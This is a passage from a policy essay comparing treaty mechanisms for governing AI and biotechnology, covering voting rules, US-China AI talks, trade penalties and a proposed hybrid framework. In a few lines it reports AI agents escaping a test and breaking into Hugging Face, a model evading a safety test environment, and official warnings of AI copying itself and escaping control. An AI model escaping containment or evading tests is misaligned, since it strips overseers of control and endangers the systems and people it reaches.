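| One NDC to the next | 5 years | 370,000-fold | 19-fold |

Nobody knows whether AI prices will keep falling this fast for five years. Even at the lowest rate in *The Price of Progress*, they would fall about 3,000-fold in that time. A procedure like Montreal's might keep up with DNA sequencing, but an AI rule could be partly out of date by the day it took effect.

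Other treaties use a technical annex, which is easier to amend, for the details that change most. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that wasn't on the list, although using it as a weapon was already illegal. The members added Novichok agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

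Drug control is a closer model for biology, because chemists keep altering molecules to escape the lists of controlled substances. Under the 1971 treaty on psychotropic drugs, WHO experts assess a substance, and a UN commission of 53 states decides by a two-thirds vote whether to control it. The decision takes full effect after 180 days. The UN's work on AI has no step that takes an expert assessment directly to a vote.

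Shipping treaties speed up amendments by treating silence as consent. Amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea needed express acceptance from two thirds of the parties, and several never got it. Under the 1974 treaty that replaced it, most technical amendments take effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage. Similarly, the European Commission can change the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months.

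Many of these systems let a government opt out of a new rule by objecting to it. Norway objected to the 1982 whaling moratorium and still hunts whales. In July 2025 the United States rejected amendments to the WHO's health regulations, which took effect for most other countries two months later. The state that opts out of a rule on handling dangerous viruses may be the one whose laboratories worried other countries.

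### The missing voting rule

The climate talks have no agreed way to vote on matters of substance. Sarfraz (2026), in *How consensus became a veto on climate action*, traces the problem to the first COP, in Berlin in 1995. The draft rules of procedure allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, but Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters refused to accept this. The parties have worked under the draft ever since, and UNFCCC records show that in 2025 they again applied all of it except rule 42, on voting. The convention requires them to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so the governments that benefit from having no voting rule can block one.

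Consensus is a little looser than unanimity. In Cancún in 2010, the conference president declared a consensus over Bolivia's objection, but presidents rarely risk overruling a powerful country. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher whom Sarfraz interviewed, says a decision can be only as strong as the least ambitious countries will accept. She blames Saudi Arabia for stalling work on aviation emissions for two decades. She also thinks the oil exporters couldn't have held out if China and India had firmly opposed them.

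In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending the convention to allow a vote as a last resort. The convention has a separate rule for amendments, so in theory three quarters of the parties could adopt this one by vote, but it would bind only those that ratified it. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026), a blog that campaigns for majority voting, reports that the proposal was still on hold in November 2026. Tuvalu asked for a working group on voting options. The first draft of that month's cover decision offered only consultations and a dialogue in June 2027, and Russia and the Arab Group rejected the draft.

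Opposition went well beyond the oil exporters. Kung (2026), in *Cop 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks*, reports that a Latin American group, the small island states, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the EU wanted to keep discussing reform. Egypt complained that nobody had properly explained the scope or intended outcome of the consultations. Ghana, speaking for the African Group, agreed that efficiency was important but found the format unhelpful. India, speaking for a group of like-minded developing countries, opposed including the subject in the cover decision. Chatterjee and Kung report that the parties couldn't agree on the agenda item about decision-making, so it moved automatically to the next session under draft rule 16.

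Majority voting might not have produced the outcome its supporters wanted. In a letter quoted in Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #6* (2026), Panama demanded a path to decisions by simple majority, to stop a few countries from paralysing the rest. Panama, Vanuatu, Belize and the Marshall Islands then objected to the Antalya Pact, which they considered too weak, and the consensus rule gave their objections force. Chatterjee and Kung estimate that groups totalling more than 100 developing countries opposed including a roadmap away from fossil fuels. There are nearly 200 parties, so a simple majority could have adopted the pact over Panama's objection. However, the EU reportedly claimed that 130 countries supported the roadmap, so it is unclear how a vote would have gone.

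### Speed and consent

Defenders of consensus argue that majority voting would let one group of countries impose decisions on others. According to Sarfraz, they fear that a majority could weaken the distinction between rich and poor countries' duties or attach new conditions to climate finance. They also argue that governments are less likely to carry out decisions they formally opposed. This is plausible, and a bigger problem for an agreement that can't penalise anyone.

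But delay also affects people who never agreed to it. Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, complains of a "small group of states" blocking progress for everyone else. By the same reasoning, a country that an escaped virus could reach has at least as good a claim to a say in the rules as the country that hosts the laboratory.

Tighter limits adopted under the Montreal Protocol are hard to call an imposition, because states consent to the procedure in advance. A government that ratifies the treaty knows that the other parties may later tighten the limits on listed chemicals, but only if majorities of both developing and developed countries agree. Richer parties also pay the agreed extra costs of developing ones, and a party that has had obligations for four years can leave with a year's notice.

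Advance consent is worth less when states can't foresee what they are accepting. In 1987 governments had some idea of what stricter CFC limits might cost, but no government ratifying an AI treaty today could estimate the cost of a tighter limit in 2031. Fast procedures are therefore easiest to justify for numbers and lists, such as a compute threshold or the DNA sequences that manufacturers must screen for. New kinds of duty, such as opening AI companies to inspectors, should normally wait for ratification, even though ratification will sometimes come too late. A majority vote is an especially poor way to settle whether heritable genome editing is acceptable, because that dispute is mainly ethical.

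A vote is also of limited use to a government that can't follow the discussion. *After Antalya* (Rekers and Rekers, 2026) draws on the barriers facing South American civil society groups to argue that fair participation depends on who can attend, understand and be heard. Small delegations face some of the same barriers. The Montreal Protocol gives its parties at least six months to study a proposed adjustment before they meet to consider it. An AI agreement could shorten that period, but the countries with the fewest specialists would find it hardest to respond in time.

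## Getting rival states and companies to join and comply

Even the fastest voting rule binds only the states that have joined. The United States and China develop most of the world's leading AI systems, and neither has accepted an international limit on what its companies may build. Many other governments can't build such systems and worry that rules written now will keep them from gaining the ability.

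### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, China and the United States made a short written commitment on AI. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The commitment is seventh of the eight outcomes in Xinhua's list, reprinted in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House used nearly the same words, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but called the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. It reported that Xi had agreed to this term, but China's list still calls the technology AI.

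Neither text limits what anyone may build. The White House also didn't define an incident, as Stan points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, and a narrow definition like that seems sensible. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a largely Chinese group of experts, counted more than 7,900 AI incidents worldwide in 2024, far too many for diplomats to alert each other to every one.

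CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly recommends that the American and Chinese governments get into the habit of talking before they need to. Under a 1972 agreement, American and Soviet naval officers met every year to review dangerous encounters at sea, and historians generally credit the agreement with making such encounters rarer. But a channel doesn't work if one side refuses to use it, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

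The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they would do "joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying, in the same sentence, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that it shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions". These are very different rules, since a drone that picks its own target has made a military decision but perhaps not taken a major action.

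Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. A written text might have settled which rule the leaders meant. China's account has only a general line about keeping AI "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Two years earlier, the White House had at least put in writing that President Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

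Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. The two governments also seem to want different things from their dialogue on AI. China calls it an "important pathway", according to *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that such dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Washington has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

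### China's warnings about AI

Chinese officials have warned about losing control of AI in increasingly strong terms. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the change to a safety framework of September 2024, which could not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A version published a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the latest framework warns of a possible "self-accelerating trend" in AI. Since May 2026, guidelines on AI agents have also told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.

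On 16 November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view, and that it doesn't call for slowing down.

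Other Chinese officials are more worried about America's lead. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. The state newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's appeal to slow AI development a Cold War tactic. Even Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), which takes the appeal seriously, warns against using it as a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry. China's leaders, like Washington's, probably fear both losing control of AI and losing the race to build it, and the second fear makes it harder to act on the first.

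Recent accidents give the American and Chinese governments a practical reason to talk. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with a Chinese model because American models, which were more tightly restricted, were less useful for the task. A month later another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around a test environment built by Britain's AI Security Institute.

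Rival states can accept intrusive checks without trusting each other. Wasil and colleagues describe how the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty let American and Russian inspectors stay at certain sites around the clock and check every vehicle large enough to carry a restricted item. But that treaty covered missiles, which neither country needed for its economy, whereas both governments expect AI to make their countries richer.

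Institutions can offer powerful states influence in return for joining. The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, a precedent that might appeal to both the United States and China. Rivalry can sometimes lead a government to join. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* notes that the United States joined the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments, during Trump's first term, perhaps to limit Chinese influence.

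### Reaching companies and laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a fairly complete model for applying a treaty to companies through national law. Each party must make it a crime for anyone on its territory, and for its citizens abroad, to do what the convention forbids states to do. It must also name a national authority to deal with the inspectors. A company that makes listed chemicals therefore reports to its own government, which reports to the international organisation.

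How a treaty applies within a country depends on that country's courts. In the United States, prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention after she spread chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court threw out her conviction in 2014 because Congress had not made clear that the law covered such a local crime. An AI treaty with vague duties would give courts in different countries even more room to disagree.

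The UN Security Council can require states to pass laws without first getting them to ratify a treaty. In 2004, after a Pakistani scientist's nuclear smuggling network was exposed, it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution already applies to anyone who uses AI to help such a group make a virus. But any of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto a similar resolution on AI itself.

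National law suits frontier AI quite well, since one American law and one Chinese law would cover nearly all the leading developers. Gene editing is much more scattered. A government can license fertility clinics and high-security laboratories, but it can't monitor every place where someone could use a CRISPR kit. It may do better to focus on laboratories' suppliers, for example by funding only scientists who buy DNA from companies that screen orders. That condition won't affect someone who works without public money and buys DNA abroad.

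AI companies that try to restrain themselves without a legal mandate risk breaking antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

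American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to release products more slowly could well be one. Similar public statements are much weaker evidence of an agreement, because executives can share an opinion without agreeing to anything. Courts also generally protect companies that ask the government for regulation, even when they ask together. The subscribers may therefore lose their suit, but it could still do harm if company lawyers tell executives to stay away from safety talks. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

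A limit set by national law largely avoids the problem, because each company is obeying its government rather than making a deal with its rivals. A treaty would make such a law easier to pass, since the government could tell its companies that their foreign competitors face the same limit.

### Disagreements that can stay at home

*Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* (Gupta, Biermann and colleagues, 2024) emphasises that prohibitions carry moral judgements. Joining a treaty that bans a practice therefore means condemning it. This can block agreement, as the UN's attempt to ban human cloning shows. When talks began in 2001, almost every government opposed cloning to produce a child. France and Germany wanted to ban only that, but the United States and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research, which Britain and China wanted to allow. The talks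 produced no treaty, only a non-binding declaration that the General Assembly adopted in 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

Governments could have left embryo research to national law and still banned the practice they all opposed. The same approach could work for converging technologies if negotiators ask who bears the consequences of each difference between national laws.

| What countries disagree about | Who bears the consequences | What an agreement would need to settle |
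|---|---|---|
| Heritable editing for a country's own residents | Mostly the edited children and their descendants | Perhaps only a public registry |
| Selling heritable editing to visitors from countries that ban it | Families, doctors and courts in the visitors' countries | Notice to the home country; who pays if the edit goes wrong |
| Police use of facial recognition at home | The country's own residents | Nothing for international safety, though human rights law may apply |
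| Releasing insects with a gene drive, a genetic change built to spread through a wild population | Every country the insects can reach | Consent of neighbouring countries |
| Publishing a model that helps people design dangerous viruses | Potentially everyone | A common limit |

This approach has a moral drawback. A person whom the police wrongly arrest because of a faulty AI system is harmed even if the error stays inside one country. International law also treats some domestic wrongs, such as torture, as the concern of all countries. Countries that want AI rules based on human rights have the Council of Europe's treaty, and they could keep developing it among themselves. If they made those rights a condition of any agreement on dangerous models, China would probably not join, and it is one of the two countries such an agreement needs most.

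Differences in national policy can also begin to affect other countries later. People with edited genes will travel and have children, and a company that perfects facial recognition in one country may sell it in many others. An agreement would therefore need a way to reopen questions it had left to national law.

### What poorer countries would get

*The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) describes how countries without frontier AI companies received several offers within a fortnight in July 2026. The UN held its first global dialogue, the head of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded American standards body, and China presented its new cooperation organisation to the developing world. The United States was already leading Pax Silica, a coalition that makes access to chips conditional on political alignment. Schoemaker argues that most governments could choose which plan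 to support but had little say in the contents of any of them.

The fear that rules will lock in today's leaders has a precedent. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. The others agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for a promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology and a much vaguer promise of disarmament. Nearly every country accepted these terms, but India never did.

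Climate finance is the Paris Agreement's nearest equivalent to offering access to AI. In 2024 rich countries agreed to lead in mobilising $300 billion a year by 2035, after developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion. Much of the money comes as loans, but a government can spend money on what it needs most, and a solar plant keeps working if the donor withdraws its support. Access to AI is cheaper to give and easier to take away. An American company or the US government can cut off a hospital in Ghana overnight. An open model avoids that dependence, but its developer can't withdraw it after release.

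Medicines are harder to share than money or software. The first approved CRISPR therapy, for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder, costs $2.2 million per patient in the United States, while most people with sickle cell disease live in sub-Saharan Africa. A free licence wouldn't be enough, because patients also need chemotherapy and weeks in a well-equipped hospital. Rich countries also tend to serve themselves first when supplies are short. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the international programme COVAX planned to deliver two billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half.

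Poorer countries bargain better when they have something richer ones want. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines it couldn't afford. In 2011 the World Health Organization's members agreed that countries would share samples of flu viruses with pandemic potential, and that manufacturers using them would pay an annual contribution and promise a share of their vaccines or other products in a pandemic. Developing countries could bargain in much the same way over AI and biology by offering incident reports, inspections or biological samples.

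Wasil and colleagues found that both the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons offer technical help to attract members. But such help can also spread the ability to make weapons. For example, India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

Help with regulation carries much less of this risk. Training a Kenyan official to assess a gene-editing trial or test an AI system costs little and gives nobody a weapon. The donor also gains a better-supervised partner. This is probably the easiest kind of help to agree on, though a government that wants medicines and computing power won't be satisfied with training courses.

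### Making it costly to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol used both trade restrictions and financial help to get countries to join. From 1990, its parties could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and they later stopped exporting CFCs to them as well. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by showing that it complied with the treaty's limits. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances, joined in 1992, and trade was probably the main reason. China and India refused to join without financial help. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after richer countries had created a fund to help them switch from CFCs.

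The parties also used both methods on Russia, which admitted in 1995 that it could not stop producing CFCs on time. They restricted its exports of the chemicals while foreign donors paid to close the factories, and production stopped around the end of 2000. To do this, governments had to say openly that a large power was breaking the rules. Under the Paris Agreement, governments may hesitate to punish others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures, according to Harvard International Review.

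Trade penalties even helped bring the United States into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required members to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. American manufacturers warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if their country didn't join, and lobbied for the treaty. The Senate approved it in April 1997, five days before it took effect. The government also supported the treaty for security reasons, so trade was only part of the explanation.

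The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar penalty in climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club adopt a common minimum price on carbon dioxide and put the same small tariff on everything they import from non-members. He modelled 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, no effective club was stable, because each region gained by leaving. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100, many stayed out even with a 10% tariff.

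A country joins if the penalty for staying out would cost more than the policy. Suppose cutting emissions would cost a country $5 billion a year on balance, and it sells $400 billion of goods to club members. A 3% tariff would take up to $12 billion, so it joins. If the largest economies stay outside the club, the same country might sell only $150 billion to members. The tariff would then take at most $4.5 billion, and staying out would be cheaper.

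Nordhaus chose small tariffs partly because they slightly benefit the countries that impose them, which makes the threat believable. He also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and wanted trade law changed to forbid it. Such a ban is hard to imagine now, since the United States and China have put much larger tariffs on each other's goods for other reasons. In a related measure, the European Union charges for the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and a few other goods. This has given exporting countries such as Turkey a reason to price carbon at home, but has brought no comparable change in the United States.

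A tariff on all goods could also punish countries that refuse AI or biosafety rules, but governments have mostly preferred to restrict equipment.

| Measure | What outsiders lose | How they can get it back |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in CFCs and some products containing them | Join, or show that they comply |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Trade in certain listed chemicals | Join |
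| Nordhaus's climate club (proposed) | A few per cent on all exports to members | Join and adopt the carbon price |
| American chip controls on China | The most advanced AI chips | No safety commitment would end them |

Chip controls therefore do little to persuade China to accept safety rules, whatever their military value. China can't get better chips by admitting inspectors, so it has a strong reason to make its own. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it may buy with a licence, while it tries to build its own supply. He thinks it is probably many years behind. The World Internet Conference report argues that such controls haven't stopped the spread of AI and may weaken the countries that impose them. Its mostly Chinese contributors have an interest in that conclusion, but Kimi K3 shows that the controls haven't stopped Chinese models from becoming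 capable enough to cause safety problems.

Controls on biological equipment have a similar gap. The Australia Group, in which more than 40 governments coordinate their export rules, lists automated machines that can make long strands of DNA accurately. China isn't a member and has large gene-synthesis companies. In groups that decide by consensus, a single member can also block updates to the lists. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of doing this in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and dual-use goods.

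Penalties work best when most of the market has already joined. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until its members represented at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, and the United States was one of its strongest supporters. If both the United States and China refused to join an AI agreement, the remaining countries would still have leverage over the supply of advanced chips. A Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold these supplies from both powers, but they would be very unlikely to do so because they rely on American military protection.

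Smaller countries can set a standard without the largest ones. Gupta and colleagues point out in their geoengineering study that the 1997 treaty against landmines influenced American conduct even though the United States never joined. But several European countries bordering Russia have since left the treaty because they fear an invasion. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017.

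## Designs that adapt the Paris model

Several authors want an AI agreement that nearly every country could join, like the Paris Agreement, but with stricter duties. Some start from the Paris Agreement and add inspections. Others start from its parent treaty, the 1992 climate convention, and look for a way to move from general aims to specific duties in less than the 23 years governments took to reach Paris. All of these designs cover only AI. The multi-technology proposals described earlier use methods other than national pledges, such as Abbott's networks of regulators or the yearly grades from Metzl's UN body.

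### Paris with nuclear-style checks

Palacio (2026), a former Spanish foreign minister, proposes the most direct adaptation in *What AI Governance Demands*. Her "AI Paris Agreement" keeps the original's voluntary commitments, regular updates, mutual pressure and broad membership. She takes from nuclear non-proliferation the lesson that states which don't trust one another also need testing, limits and verification.

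Her agreement would define frontier models and set thresholds above which they face closer scrutiny. It would require incident reports and the protection of model weights. Independent testers would examine systems that could endanger cybersecurity, biological safety, critical infrastructure or military decision-making. Technical bodies would help keep the rules current, and political bodies could impose consequences on anyone who ignored a commitment.

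Little of this design comes from the Paris Agreement. It combines voluntary commitments with mandatory incident reports, but Palacio doesn't explain which duties governments could choose for themselves. She also doesn't specify where the thresholds would lie, who would sit on the political bodies or what penalties they could impose. Independent testing of military AI would be especially hard to obtain, since the Council of Europe's treaty exempts defence and the UN's scientific panel is limited to non-military uses. But her design does treat biological risk as a reason for stricter rules on an AI model, a link between the two fields that existing agreements mostly lack.

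Harvard International Review is more doubtful about copying Paris. It says that letting countries choose their own targets helped bring them in, but warns that the same freedom lets governments promise very little, or promise what they can't deliver, and free ride on the rest. It expects the United States and China to be even less willing to regulate themselves over AI than over climate change, and offers no mechanism to change that. It reports that most experts who compare the two fields would rather copy the IPCC than the climate treaties. The article still favours a broad agreement as a symbol that rivals can cooperate. That is a weak reason to negotiate one, because a symbolic treaty could also let governments claim that they had dealt with the problem.

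The World Internet Conference report, by a largely Chinese group, also takes its main climate lesson from the IPCC. For enforcement, it draws on the IAEA's inspections and the World Trade Organization's (WTO) binding rulings on disputes. The WTO is a less encouraging precedent than it was, because it stopped hearing appeals in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

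### Starting from the parent convention

Villalobos and Maas worried in 2024 that two rival AI treaties would emerge. The United States and its allies would write one on model safety, with limits loose enough to protect their advantage. China might lead developing countries in writing another that put more weight on sharing benefits. They were partly right, as China has founded its own organisation with many developing countries, but the United States has stayed out of the Paris Call instead of leading a rival group.

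A framework convention could bring both groups into one treaty, with loosely worded duties on safety and on benefits that later protocols would make specific. The drawback is how long protocols take. Villalobos and Maas count the years between the dates on which each parent treaty and its later agreements took effect:

| Parent treaty | Later agreement | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Climate convention | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
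| Climate convention | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biodiversity convention | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Ozone convention | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |

To explain the slow cases, they cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states often choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, and that the deadlock continues into the talks on protocols.

Their solution is to write precise duties into the convention wherever states already agree and leave only the disputed subjects vague. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this. It set detailed rules on moving waste across borders but left liability for damage to a later protocol. States adopted that protocol in 1999, and it still hadn't taken effect 25 years later. This delay supports putting as much as possible into the first text.

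Villalobos and Maas would also list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. An international body would verify compliance from the start. Failing that, the COP could at least strengthen a basic checking system without waiting for a protocol. Countries that met the treaty's standards would get access to other members' markets and to some of the benefits of AI.

This design keeps the climate convention's broad scope and its COP, but not the national pledges of Paris. It leaves open what states actually agree on. Its possible red lines include bans on highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, might act against their developers' intentions or would be very easy to misuse. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the first of these bans could outlaw popular products. Governments have agreed in UN resolutions that AI should be "safe, secure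 and trustworthy", probably because the phrase commits them to so little. Deadlines do not guarantee action either. In the non-proliferation treaty of 1968, the nuclear powers promised to pursue talks on disarmament in good faith, but they still have their weapons.

Who writes the first draft of a treaty can also affect which countries join it. India has stayed out of the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, and Brazil did until 2022, partly because neither had helped to negotiate it. A small group could draft an AI convention faster, but the countries it left out might refuse to join.

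Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues propose a similar structure with a much stronger centre in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024). CIGI, the Canadian think tank that published the paper, lists three challenges the convention would address: sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate choices about its future. Supporting protocols, including one on risks to public safety and security, would contain the details.

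Under the convention described by Scholefield and colleagues, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk. Nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. The design follows the climate convention in setting general aims and adding protocols later. The laboratory and the ban have no equivalent in climate policy, and they would require the United States and China to hand their companies' most valuable research to an institution that neither controls.

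The thresholds are also hard to apply, because someone has to judge what counts as tolerable. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty uses numbers instead. It reserves training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory and bans it above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Numbers are easier to check, but some models already on sale almost certainly exceed the second limit. A verbal threshold lasts longer, but people will argue over how it applies to every important model.

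Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty without a new laboratory. It would require developers above a compute threshold to pass audits, and would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development if the risks are unacceptable. Several governments already have such institutes, so this is probably the easiest of the stricter designs to start. However, an institute might hesitate to stop its own country's leading company while foreign rivals continued.

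### Paris and a multi-technology agreement, part by part

Extending any of these designs beyond AI means deciding whether each mechanism of the Paris Agreement would serve the same purpose for several technologies.

| Part | Paris Agreement | What a multi-technology agreement would need | Gap and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Warming well below 2°C, and 1.5°C if possible | Fair access to benefits, and no global disaster from a short list of activities | Large: no single number covers both, and states disagree about some aims |
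| Who sets duties | Each government, for itself | Each government for aid and openness; all members together for the dangerous activities | Large for dangers, because the least careful state would choose the weakest duty; small for aid |
| Unit | Tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | A separate measure for each activity | Large: chip hours, DNA orders and brain implants can't be added up |
| Reporting | Emissions and progress, every two years | A shared basic form each year, plus urgent reports of accidents | Moderate: forms are easy to agree on, but companies hold most of the facts |
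| Review | Experts check the reports; a global stocktake every five years | Yearly assessment, and inspectors for the dangerous activities | Large: neither AI nor biological weapons has an international inspectorate |
| Revision | New NDCs every five years; joint decisions by consensus | Lists and thresholds that a large majority can change within months | Large for AI, which changes fastest; moderate for biology |
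| Compliance | A committee that can't punish | Help for states that struggle, and trade limits for those that refuse | Large: trade limits need most of the market inside the agreement |
| Exit | No notice for three years, then a year's wait | The same delay, and continued inspection of what a state built as a member | Moderate: the delay is easy to copy, but later inspections aren't |

The reporting gap is partly about speed. Carbon dioxide accumulates slowly, so a report every two years is usually soon enough, but a virus can reach another continent in a day. The World Health Organization's health regulations require governments to report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. A serious laboratory accident or an escaped AI agent would need a similar deadline.

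The Paris Agreement is stricter than the main arms treaties only in its rules on withdrawal. A state can leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A longer notice period would give other governments more time to respond, but a country that left a safety agreement would still have its AI models and viruses, and its past compliance wouldn't protect anyone from what it did next. Under the Paris Agreement, the emissions a country avoided before leaving stay out of the atmosphere.

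### Pledges with a binding minimum

The gaps are smallest where states help one another or publish information, so a single framework convention could rely on national pledges for those activities. The gaps are largest where one state's failure could harm everyone, and there the same convention could set common binding rules.

Every two years, each government would pledge action on capacity, transparency and access. A rich country might promise to train laboratory inspectors, pay for computing time or license a gene therapy cheaply. A poorer one might promise to register its gene-editing trials or publish the results of AI tests in its own languages. Officials couldn't add these pledges together, but they could check whether each government had kept its promises. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), written for the UN's yearly AI meeting, similarly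 separates a framework for evaluating frontier AI from one for capacity and access.

The binding rules would apply to every member and cover very few activities. A first list might be:

- A laboratory may make a dangerous virus more contagious or more deadly only with a licence, and must admit international inspectors.
- Companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it must screen for dangerous sequences and check their customers.
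- A developer may not publish the weights of a model that, according to agreed tests, gives novices substantial help with weapons that could kill on a massive scale.
- Developers must be able to shut down their most capable models, and must promptly report any that escape their control.

National laws would apply these rules to companies and scientists, and inspectors would check compliance by the methods described earlier. The members could update the list of DNA sequences or the model tests by a vote like the one in the Montreal Protocol. The last of the four rules is the most debatable, because the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not cause a catastrophe, so one escape is tolerable in some cases. The rule still belongs on the list because nobody can guarantee that the world could recover from the escape of a much more capable system.

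Heritable genome editing, nanomaterials and brain implants are not on the list. All can do serious harm, but one bad clinic or product wouldn't endanger the world. The embryo-editing clinic from the earlier example could therefore stay open under this hybrid. Its government might pledge to record the clinic's work in a public registry and notify the patients' home country, but people who think the practice is wrong everywhere would find that inadequate.

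A binding minimum doesn't have to be very strict to be useful. In the earlier example of ten laboratories, each had a 5% yearly chance of causing a disaster, which the best safety rules could cut to 0.1%. Suppose all ten states accept only a modest rule that cuts each risk to 1%:

| Arrangement | Joint risk per year |
|---|---|
| All ten accept the modest rule | 9.6% |
| Nine pledge the best rules; one changes nothing | 6% |
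| Eight pledge the best rules; two change nothing | 10.5% |
| The same, but two of the eight programmes move to the lax states | 19% |

Strict pledges are better than the modest rule if only one state ignores them and no work moves to that state. With two such states, the modest rule is slightly better, and it leaves no lax state for work to move to. The figures are invented. A joint risk of 9.6% would be intolerable if the disaster were a pandemic, but negotiators could tighten a common rule later, whereas under a pledge system they can't make the least careful state do anything.

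### The Secretary-General's call

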